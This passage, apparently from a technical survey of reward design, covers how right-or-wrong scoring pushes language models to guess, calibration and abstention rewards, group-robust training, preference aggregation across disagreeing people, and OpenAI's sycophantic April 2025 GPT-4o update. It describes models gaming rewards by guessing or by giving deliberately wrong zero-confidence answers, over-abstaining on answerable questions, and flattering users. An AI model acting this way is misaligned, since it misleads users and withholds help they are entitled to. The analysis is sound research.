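Most of the mathematics and search experiments above gave a response 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer scored the same as an admission that the model doesn't know. Suppose a GRPO group contains four correct answers, eight wrong ones and four that read "I don't know". The wrong answers and the "I don't know" responses all have an advantage of −0.58, so training discourages the honest responses as much as the false ones.

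### When a guess pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, its expected score is p if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response on such a test, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

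A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the penalty must be

L = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.)

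| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Giving t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. GRPO would even compute the same advantages, because shifting or rescaling all the rewards doesn't change the advantages.

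### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues call a plausible falsehood a hallucination, and argue that pretraining would cause some even if every statement in the training text were true. Their proof compares writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. Half the statements to be sorted come from the training distribution, and the other half are random falsehoods. A language model can do this task if we count a statement as "accepted" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. The result is

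error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration. It compares how often accepted statements occur in the model's output and in real text.

The factor of 2 arises because each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the sorting test, but any falsehood the model accepts makes up more than 1/E of what the model writes. If a calibrated model rejects true statements, it must still write rejected statements about as often as they occur in real text. Nearly all of these will be false, since the true ones can account for at most V/E of the output.

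Each birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, and no pattern helps a model predict the birthday of a person whom the training text never mentions. The share of facts that appear exactly once estimates how much the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier form of this argument, without prompts or "I don't know" responses. The newer theorem subtracts correction terms from this lower bound, about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and 1 point with a billion.

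The argument depends on calibration, which cross-entropy encourages. If δ isn't close to zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no false statements, but its loss would be very high. Later training can give up some calibration to avoid errors, so hallucination isn't inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers what it can with a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

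### Why later training doesn't remove them

Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for encouraging models to guess. Of the ten they examined from influential leaderboards, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies out of ten, and its suggested scores are 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply but 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors. Developers choose data, training methods and models partly by such scores, so the scores can favour guessing even if no model is trained on them.

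This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much hallucination it accounts for. The effect is more direct when a benchmark is also used as a training reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GRPO on GSM8K, where any response without the right number gets zero reward.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table use the penalties derived above.

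| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, both models score below 0, which is what a model that never answers would get.

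*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 *Nature* version of the paper, repeated the comparison. GPT-5-mini scored 16.0% and o4-mini 20.6%. With instructions to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. The older model, o4-mini, had led only because it guessed more often.

The *Nature* paper also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This lowered accuracy for all four models, and GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%. But when the question stated that a wrong answer would lose as much as a right answer would gain, the same method raised all four models' scores, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who judged the method by accuracy would therefore reject it, even though it improved the scores that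 penalized wrong answers.

Even when told the penalty, the models judged their own knowledge poorly. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to judge its own chance of being right. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

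reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence loses 1. Any answer with zero confidence earns 0.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

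The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true confidence. If it has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Adding rewards together can let a model sacrifice one for another, and not every confidence score prevents this. With the Brier score alone, a model could score perfectly by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating zero confidence. Adding the logarithmic score to the correctness reward, in place of the Brier score, would cause a similar problem. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would expect 0.5 for correctness and −0.693 for confidence, a total of −0.193, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero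 confidence would score 0. The wrong answer would score higher whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, once on mathematics and once on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. To make the model uncertain, they removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence. "Other tasks" are benchmarks outside the training domain.

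| Training task | Reward | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
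| | With Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Training with the Brier score lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points and greatly improved calibration. After HotpotQA training with the ordinary reward, the calibration errors were 0.37 and 0.46, matching the shares of wrong answers (37% and 46%), as we'd expect if the model claimed near-certainty every time. On HotpotQA, its stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

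The comparison is a little unfair, because the ordinary reward never trained the model to state a confidence. A stronger baseline was a second model trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right. It nearly matched the Brier reward on the training tasks, with errors of 0.07 and 0.10, but did worse on other tasks. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty helped slightly, reducing its HotpotQA error from 0.37 to 0.34.

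An average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. A well-calibrated model can also give bad answers. As the *Nature* paper points out, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. Someone must still decide when the model should withhold an answer.

### Training models to abstain

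The simplest approach is to score abstaining differently from answering wrongly. TruthRL, a 2025 method, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different rewards for abstaining on several models and datasets. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

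*KARL* (2026) found that fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer can push a model into an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If 12 responses are wrong and four abstain, each abstention has an advantage of 1.73. The advantage would be the same if abstaining earned −0.99 instead of 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between the two rewards. In such groups, GRPO therefore encourages abstention just as strongly whatever threshold the developer intended. If the model starts abstaining every time, all the advantages are zero and the reward can no longer train it to answer.

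Several 2026 methods try to prevent this by making the reward for abstaining depend on the question:

- *REIN* (2026) penalises an abstention if another response to the same prompt was correct.
- *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, pays less for abstaining on questions where the agent has a better chance of success. It also limits the reward on very hard questions and reduces it further if training starts to collapse.
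- *TIAR* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining from 1, when every attempt at a question fails, to −1, when every attempt succeeds.

Not all of these rules set a sensible threshold. Under REIN's rule, a model with a 5% chance of answering correctly would have a 54% chance of at least one success in 15 other attempts, so the method would often penalise it for declining a question it nearly always gets wrong. TIAR's changing reward keeps the same threshold as TruthRL, a 50% success rate, at which answering and abstaining are both worth 0. It changes only the strength of the incentive on either side.

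### Can a model abstain too much?

A model that never answers makes no mistakes, but it is useless. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, the lowest was 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B. A model can get a rate this low by hardly ever answering, so the hallucination rate is a poor target by itself.

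In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the facts 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama abstained on most of its remaining questions. GPT-5-Mini declined 49.7% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4%, which the paper calls over-abstaining.

A high abstention rate isn't necessarily excessive. In the *Nature* comparison, telling GPT-5-mini to guess made it answer another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about as accurate, fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right. Most users would presumably prefer "I don't know" to those guesses.

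A better test separates appropriate abstentions from inappropriate ones. *Know2Guess* (2026) includes some questions that a model should answer and others that it should decline.

| Model | Correct, when it should answer | Abstained, when it should answer | Abstained, when it should decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 6% | 92% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 44% | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 36% | 100% |
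| Llama-3-8B | 41% | – | 11% |

Qwen3-8B abstains far too often and Llama-3-8B far too rarely. The first two models show that a model can decline most of the questions it should and few that it shouldn't.

### Whose threshold?

The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. A wrong expansion of an acronym matters less than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, so any single penalty will be too high for some uses and too low for others.

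The choice of penalty can change which model looks best. AA-Omniscience's main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which is a penalty of 1. In early November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 but had the highest accuracy, 68%. The published figures imply that Carbon answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and that Fable 5.1 answered about 22% wrongly. If the models gave the same answers whatever the penalty, Fable 5.1 would lead by 9 points with no penalty, Carbon would lead by more than 40 with a penalty of 3, and the order would change at a threshold of roughly 35%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) filtered its questions to challenge frontier models, so these figures don't show how often the models are wrong in ordinary use.

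Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the question. A model that accurately estimates its chance of being right can then do well at every threshold by answering when its confidence is above the threshold and abstaining otherwise. This suits tests better than conversations, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

The Brier reward offers another solution, because it averages over all thresholds. Suppose a program shows the model's answer only if the stated confidence q exceeds t, and scores 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average score is qc + (1 − q²)/2, where c is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2qc − q², the reward Damani and colleagues use. A developer can therefore train the model first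 and let each application set its own threshold later. Weighting all thresholds equally is still a choice, and a hospital might reasonably give more weight to high ones.

### Mistakes that a threshold won't catch

Abstention helps only if the model can detect that it might be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. The model reads text as tokens instead of letters, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and found one D, so in this case improving the model's ability was a better remedy than encouraging it to abstain.

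False statements in the training text can also make a model confidently wrong, and fine-tuning on new facts can eventually increase hallucination. Invented references are harder to explain. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that publications tend to appear many times in training text, so the argument about facts that appear once would predict few errors about them. It suggests that neural networks may be bad at storing lists of publications.

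Kalai and colleagues reply that better scoring is worthwhile whatever the cause of an error. For example, under the 1-or-0 score, a model with a search engine still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing. In training, a penalty can also reduce a model's confidence in a false belief if the grader recognises the answer as wrong. But many benchmarks use language models as graders, and these sometimes mark long, incorrect solutions to mathematical problems as correct.

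## Averaging over groups of examples and of people

A mean loss weights each group in proportion to its size, so it can stay low while a model fails on a small group. Suppose 95% of a dataset is in English and 5% is in Welsh. One model has a loss of 0.1 on English and 2.0 on Welsh, for a mean of 0.195. Another has a loss of 0.2 on both, so its mean is slightly worse. If each answer is a single token, the Welsh losses correspond to a probability for the right answer of about 14% for the first model and 82% for the second.

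Worst-group training ignores the sizes of the groups and lowers the largest group loss:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

L_g is the mean loss on group g. The even model now wins by 0.2 to 2.0. The best-known method of this kind is Group DRO (DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned into a practical training algorithm. It keeps a weight q for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses:

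new q_g = q_g e^(ηL_g) / Σₕ qₕ e^(ηLₕ)

It then takes a gradient step on the loss with these weights and repeats. If the uneven model starts with equal weights and η is 0.1, the Welsh weight rises to 55% after one round. It would reach 87% after ten rounds if the losses stayed the same, but the extra weight should bring the Welsh loss down before then. SFT-GO uses a similar worst-group loss for tokens.

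### The original experiments

Sagawa and colleagues chose three tasks in which a shortcut works for most examples. In Waterbirds, a set of edited photographs, water birds usually appear in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the model must recognise blond hair, but few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, BERT, an early language model, must judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue.

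The table gives accuracy on test data. "Strong regularisation" means a large penalty on the size of the parameters for the two image tasks and early stopping for MultiNLI.

| Task | Regularisation | Mean loss: average | Mean loss: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| | Strong | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
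| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| | Strong | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| | Strong | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, the models classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. All the group losses were close to zero, so the mean and the worst-group loss had the same solution. Group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, although it helped on Waterbirds. Strong regularisation stopped the models from fitting every example, so training had to trade accuracy in some groups against accuracy in others. On Waterbirds, training on the mean loss then gave only 35.7% accuracy on the rare group's training images, while Group DRO reached 97.5%.

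A simpler remedy is to give each group a fixed weight, inversely proportional to its size. In a separate comparison, this came within 6 points of Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the image tasks. But on MultiNLI it scored 64.8%, below both the plain mean (66.4%) and Group DRO (77.7%), apparently because it overemphasized the rarest group.

Sometimes no fixed group weights will make training pick a model with balanced losses. Suppose there are three possible models, whose losses on two groups are (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). For any weights, at least one of the lopsided models has a weighted mean loss of at most 0.5, which beats the balanced model's 0.6. Worst-group training picks the balanced model, because its highest group loss is 0.6 while that of each lopsided model is 1.

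### How weights wear off

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already found that weights can lose their effect. They trained networks for 1,000 epochs to tell cats from dogs, giving one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship.

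The reason is that a network can keep lowering its cross-entropy after it has classified every training example correctly, by scaling up its parameters. If s is the overall scale and m is an example's margin, meaning its distance from the boundary between the classes, the loss is roughly e^(−sm). A weight of w makes this

we^(−sm) = e^(−s(m − (ln w)/s))

so it has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by (ln w)/s. For a weight of 256, that distance is 5.5/s, which shrinks towards zero as s grows. The final boundary depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on their weights. The proofs behind this argument cover only simplified networks, but *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments and reached the same conclusion.

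A penalty on parameter size limits s and so preserves some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't limit s and didn't help. Removing examples of one class did change the predictions, even late in training.

Byrd and Lipton saw the same fading when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, but with extreme weights it took more than 100 epochs, and people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. So weights should still matter in most fine-tuning, and the fading is mainly a concern for long runs on small datasets.

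### Groups in language-model training

Group DRO normally needs a label that says which group each example belongs to. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* by grouping mathematics problems by difficulty. They track how often at least one of the model's eight attempts at a problem succeeds, sort the problems into bins by that rate, and give more weight to bins with a high loss. For Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of test problems with at least one correct answer in eight was 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% higher, in relative terms, than with plain GRPO.

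This is good evidence that uniform weights waste effort, but weaker evidence for worst-group training. The paper defines the loss that sets the weights as the GRPO loss plus a KL penalty. GRPO's advantages sum to zero for every prompt, so at the start of each round the GRPO part is zero whether the model nearly always solves a problem or nearly always fails. The weights must therefore depend largely on the KL penalty and on changes within a round, which measure difficulty only indirectly.

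A second version left the weights unchanged and gave some bins more attempts without changing the total. It improved the results by about as much.

*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) uses related losses to reduce social bias when fine-tuning BERT models, and reports large reductions in bias with little drop in performance. But its formula for ordinary Group DRO, one of the methods it compares against, multiplies each group's mean loss by the group's share of the batch. The sum is the plain mean loss over the batch, so if the code follows the formula, the comparison provides little evidence about Group DRO.

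The shape of the loss can also harm rare groups. Cross-entropy raises the probability of the correct token and lowers that of every other token, however irrelevant. A token from a rare language is hardly ever correct, so most of its updates push it away from contexts that have nothing to do with it. *Stop Jostling* (Turumtaev, 2025) tested a loss that ignores any token whose probability is already far below that of the correct one. The test used a tiny model that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time, with 2% of the sentences rewritten in a separate alphabet to imitate a minority language.

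| Loss | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Majority perplexity | Minority perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.9% | 31.5% | 5.0 | 10.7 |
| With threshold | 52.7% | 48.7% | 14.9 | 19.9 |

The new loss made the model more accurate in both languages, but a developer who compared mean losses would have rejected it. Perplexity rose mostly because the model spread small probabilities over many irrelevant characters. Adjusting the sampling temperature can sharpen the predictions and remove much of this spread. At the best temperature for each model, minority perplexity was 6.2 with the threshold and 10.6 without it. The threshold accounts for only part of the improvement, because the best version also changed how the optimiser updates rare tokens. Without that change, minority accuracy peaked at 37.1%.

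### When balance makes no difference

Reweighting is based on the assumption that a model will do better on a group if that group counts for more in training. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this on three image datasets and one dataset of online comments. For each way of dividing the data into two groups, they fine-tuned a model on each of 11 training sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

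The results varied widely. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on old patients whether its fine-tuning data contained no old patients or only old patients. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data contained none from that source. Some groups that were rare in the original training data, or that the original model handled badly, gained almost nothing from a larger share of the fine-tuning data. This is a problem for Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high losses.

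Alloula and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on how the model represents the groups internally. If it represents old and young patients similarly, whatever it learns from one group carries over to the other. Models that represented the groups more separately tended to be more sensitive to the groups' shares of the training data, but the accompanying theorem covers only training the network's last layer. A developer can measure this separation before paying for more data from a group.

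### One reward model for people who disagree

In the examples so far, each question had a right answer. But different groups of people can want different things, and a standard reward model has to give each response a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to the average share of comparisons a response wins.

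The reward model gives response a score rₐ and predicts that people will prefer a to b with probability σ(rₐ − r_b). At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which gives

Σ_b σ(rₐ − r_b) = Σ_b p(a, b)

where p(a, b) is the share of comparisons with b that a wins. The left side increases with rₐ, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a reward model that can represent any set of scores.

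One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US scheme for low-income students. The version below uses invented numbers and assumes that everyone chooses the response that benefits them more.

| Response | Benefit to well-off students (80%) | Benefit to low-income students (20%) | Average benefit | Average share of wins |
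|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 90% |
| Grant information | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Campus photos | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0% |

Grant information has the highest average benefit, but the reward model scores essay tips higher. More data wouldn't help. If grant information were worth only 0.55 to low-income students, everyone would still make the same choices, but essay tips would have the higher average benefit (0.52 against 0.51). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover average benefit from such comparisons alone.

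The Borda count isn't majority rule either, since it can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head (*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, 2026). Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both rivals with 60% of the vote, but B wins the Borda count because it gets 40% of the vote against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The majority could make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40% and put A first with 60%.

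### How much do pooled comparisons lose?

Real choices are noisier than this, and the noise helps because people who care a lot about a difference choose more consistently than people who hardly care. The comparisons therefore carry some information about strength of feeling. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that a person prefers a to b with probability σ(β(benefit of a − benefit of b)), where a larger β means more consistent choices. In the student example, at β = 4, grant information wins 69% of its comparisons on average and essay tips win 66%, so the reward model gets the order right. At β = 10, essay tips lead by 76% to 70%, so it gets the order wrong.

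Gölz and colleagues then ask how badly a method can do with the least favourable population. If each person makes one comparison and β is large, no method can guarantee more than about 2/β of the best possible average benefit. RLHF can get as little as 1/β of it, and far less when the trained model must also stay close to a reference model. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a model whose responses no other permitted model would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons.

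*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues) is more favourable to RLHF. If the compared responses come from the same distribution as the model's own outputs before RLHF, and training clips the rewards, RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. If the distributions differ, some loss of usefulness is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is a reason to collect comparisons on the model's own responses. Neither paper measures how much usefulness real users lose.

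### Predicting a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about the response or judged it by different standards. The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. The reward model had no information about which standard each annotator used.

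They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The ordinary reward model did so 25.1% of the time. Scoring each response by the average of its predicted distribution gave a rate of 32.1% for one version of the method. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution lowered the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness was only 2 points below the ordinary model's. The benefit came from caution about disputed responses. The researchers did not train a chatbot on these scores.

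### Raising the reward of the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-group objective to people. The method first sorts annotators into groups without using group labels. It assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best fits their choices, retrains each reward model on its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In each round of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the language model to raise that group's reward. In the student example, this would favour grant information, whose lowest benefit to either group is 0.5, over essay tips, whose lowest is 0.2.

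In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with conflicting preferences. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices, and how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original Tulu2-7B's.

| Majority to minority | Prediction, majority | Prediction, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
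|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

At 2:1, the single reward model already predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. MaxMin-RLHF had the best minority win rate, with no apparent harm to the majority. However, it seems to have learned its reward models from equal numbers of each group, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row. Its lead there is 8 points for one group and 1.5 for the other, and on two other pairs of groups it is at most 3 points. With only 50 test prompts, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

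### The case against worst-group objectives

A worst-group objective can favor a poor model even when it works as intended. Suppose a third model had a loss of 0.1 on English and 0.21 on Welsh. Worst-group training would still choose the even model, with 0.2 on both. That would double the loss on English, which is 95% of the data, to reduce the loss on Welsh by 0.01. The tradeoff was much better in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. With the best settings for each method, Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points.

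Noise is a more serious problem. If one group of annotators chooses at random, the best possible loss on its comparisons is 0.693, the loss from giving each answer a probability of one half. That group will have the highest loss however long training continues, and the objective will give no weight to any other group whose loss is below 0.693. The same happens if a group's task is harder. Very small groups are also easy to memorise. In one Waterbirds run with Group DRO, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest.

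Someone must also decide what the groups are. MaxMin-RLHF recovered its groups perfectly, but it had only two, which GPT-4 had simulated to be different. Real people may not fall into clear groups, and a few comparisons from each person may not be enough to sort them.

Newer methods avoid focusing entirely on the worst-off group. Group Robust Preference Optimization, a 2024 method that shares the initials GRPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization, applies Group DRO's gradually adjusted weights to preference training. According to *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), it also scales the weights by group size so that small groups are not at a disadvantage. *APPA* (2026) objects that training on only the worst-off group at each step discards what the other groups could contribute, so it gives every group some weight at every step. The objection is fair for MaxMin-RLHF but less so for Group DRO, whose weights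 never reach zero.

### Different answers for different groups

All of these methods aim for a model that treats everyone alike. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) introduces GLHF, which instead learns a single model that takes a user's groups into account. It aims to serve each group about as well as the best fixed choice for that group would. The groups can overlap, and each person needs to make only one comparison. If the student chatbot gave grant information to low-income students and essay tips to everyone else, the average benefit would be 0.68, higher than any single response given to everyone could achieve.

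Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best fixed choice was worth 1.08 times as much as what GLHF provided, compared with 1.28 times for Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is a far simpler problem than training a chatbot, which has to write text.

Noise within a group does less damage here because each group is measured against its own best fixed choice, not against the other groups' losses. Small groups remain difficult because the bound on the error is roughly proportional to 1/√(Tp), where T is the number of people who made comparisons and p is the group's share of the population. The bound is therefore about ten times as large for a group of 1% as for the whole population. GLHF also requires information about a user's groups, both in training and in use. The student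 chatbot would have to be given a family's income, or ask for it, before it could decide whether to mention the grant.

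## Adding up reward signals: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Besides pooling different people's judgements, developers often add up several reward signals for the same response, such as scores for correctness, safety and user approval. OpenAI did this when training an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model, released in April 2025, was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that its responses were geared towards pleasing users rather than giving them honest or useful advice. The responses flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

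OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, gives the fullest explanation. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company published no weights and did not say what the primary signal measured, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

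The model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. It also did well in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines discourage it. OpenAI decided the users' positive reactions outweighed the testers' doubts.

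The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

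In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI's teams blamed the update on giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked, which fits the official explanation. OpenAI also wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

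The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged, so the new reward can't be the whole cause. It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was, because OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how the company shapes its models.

### How flattery can win a weighted sum

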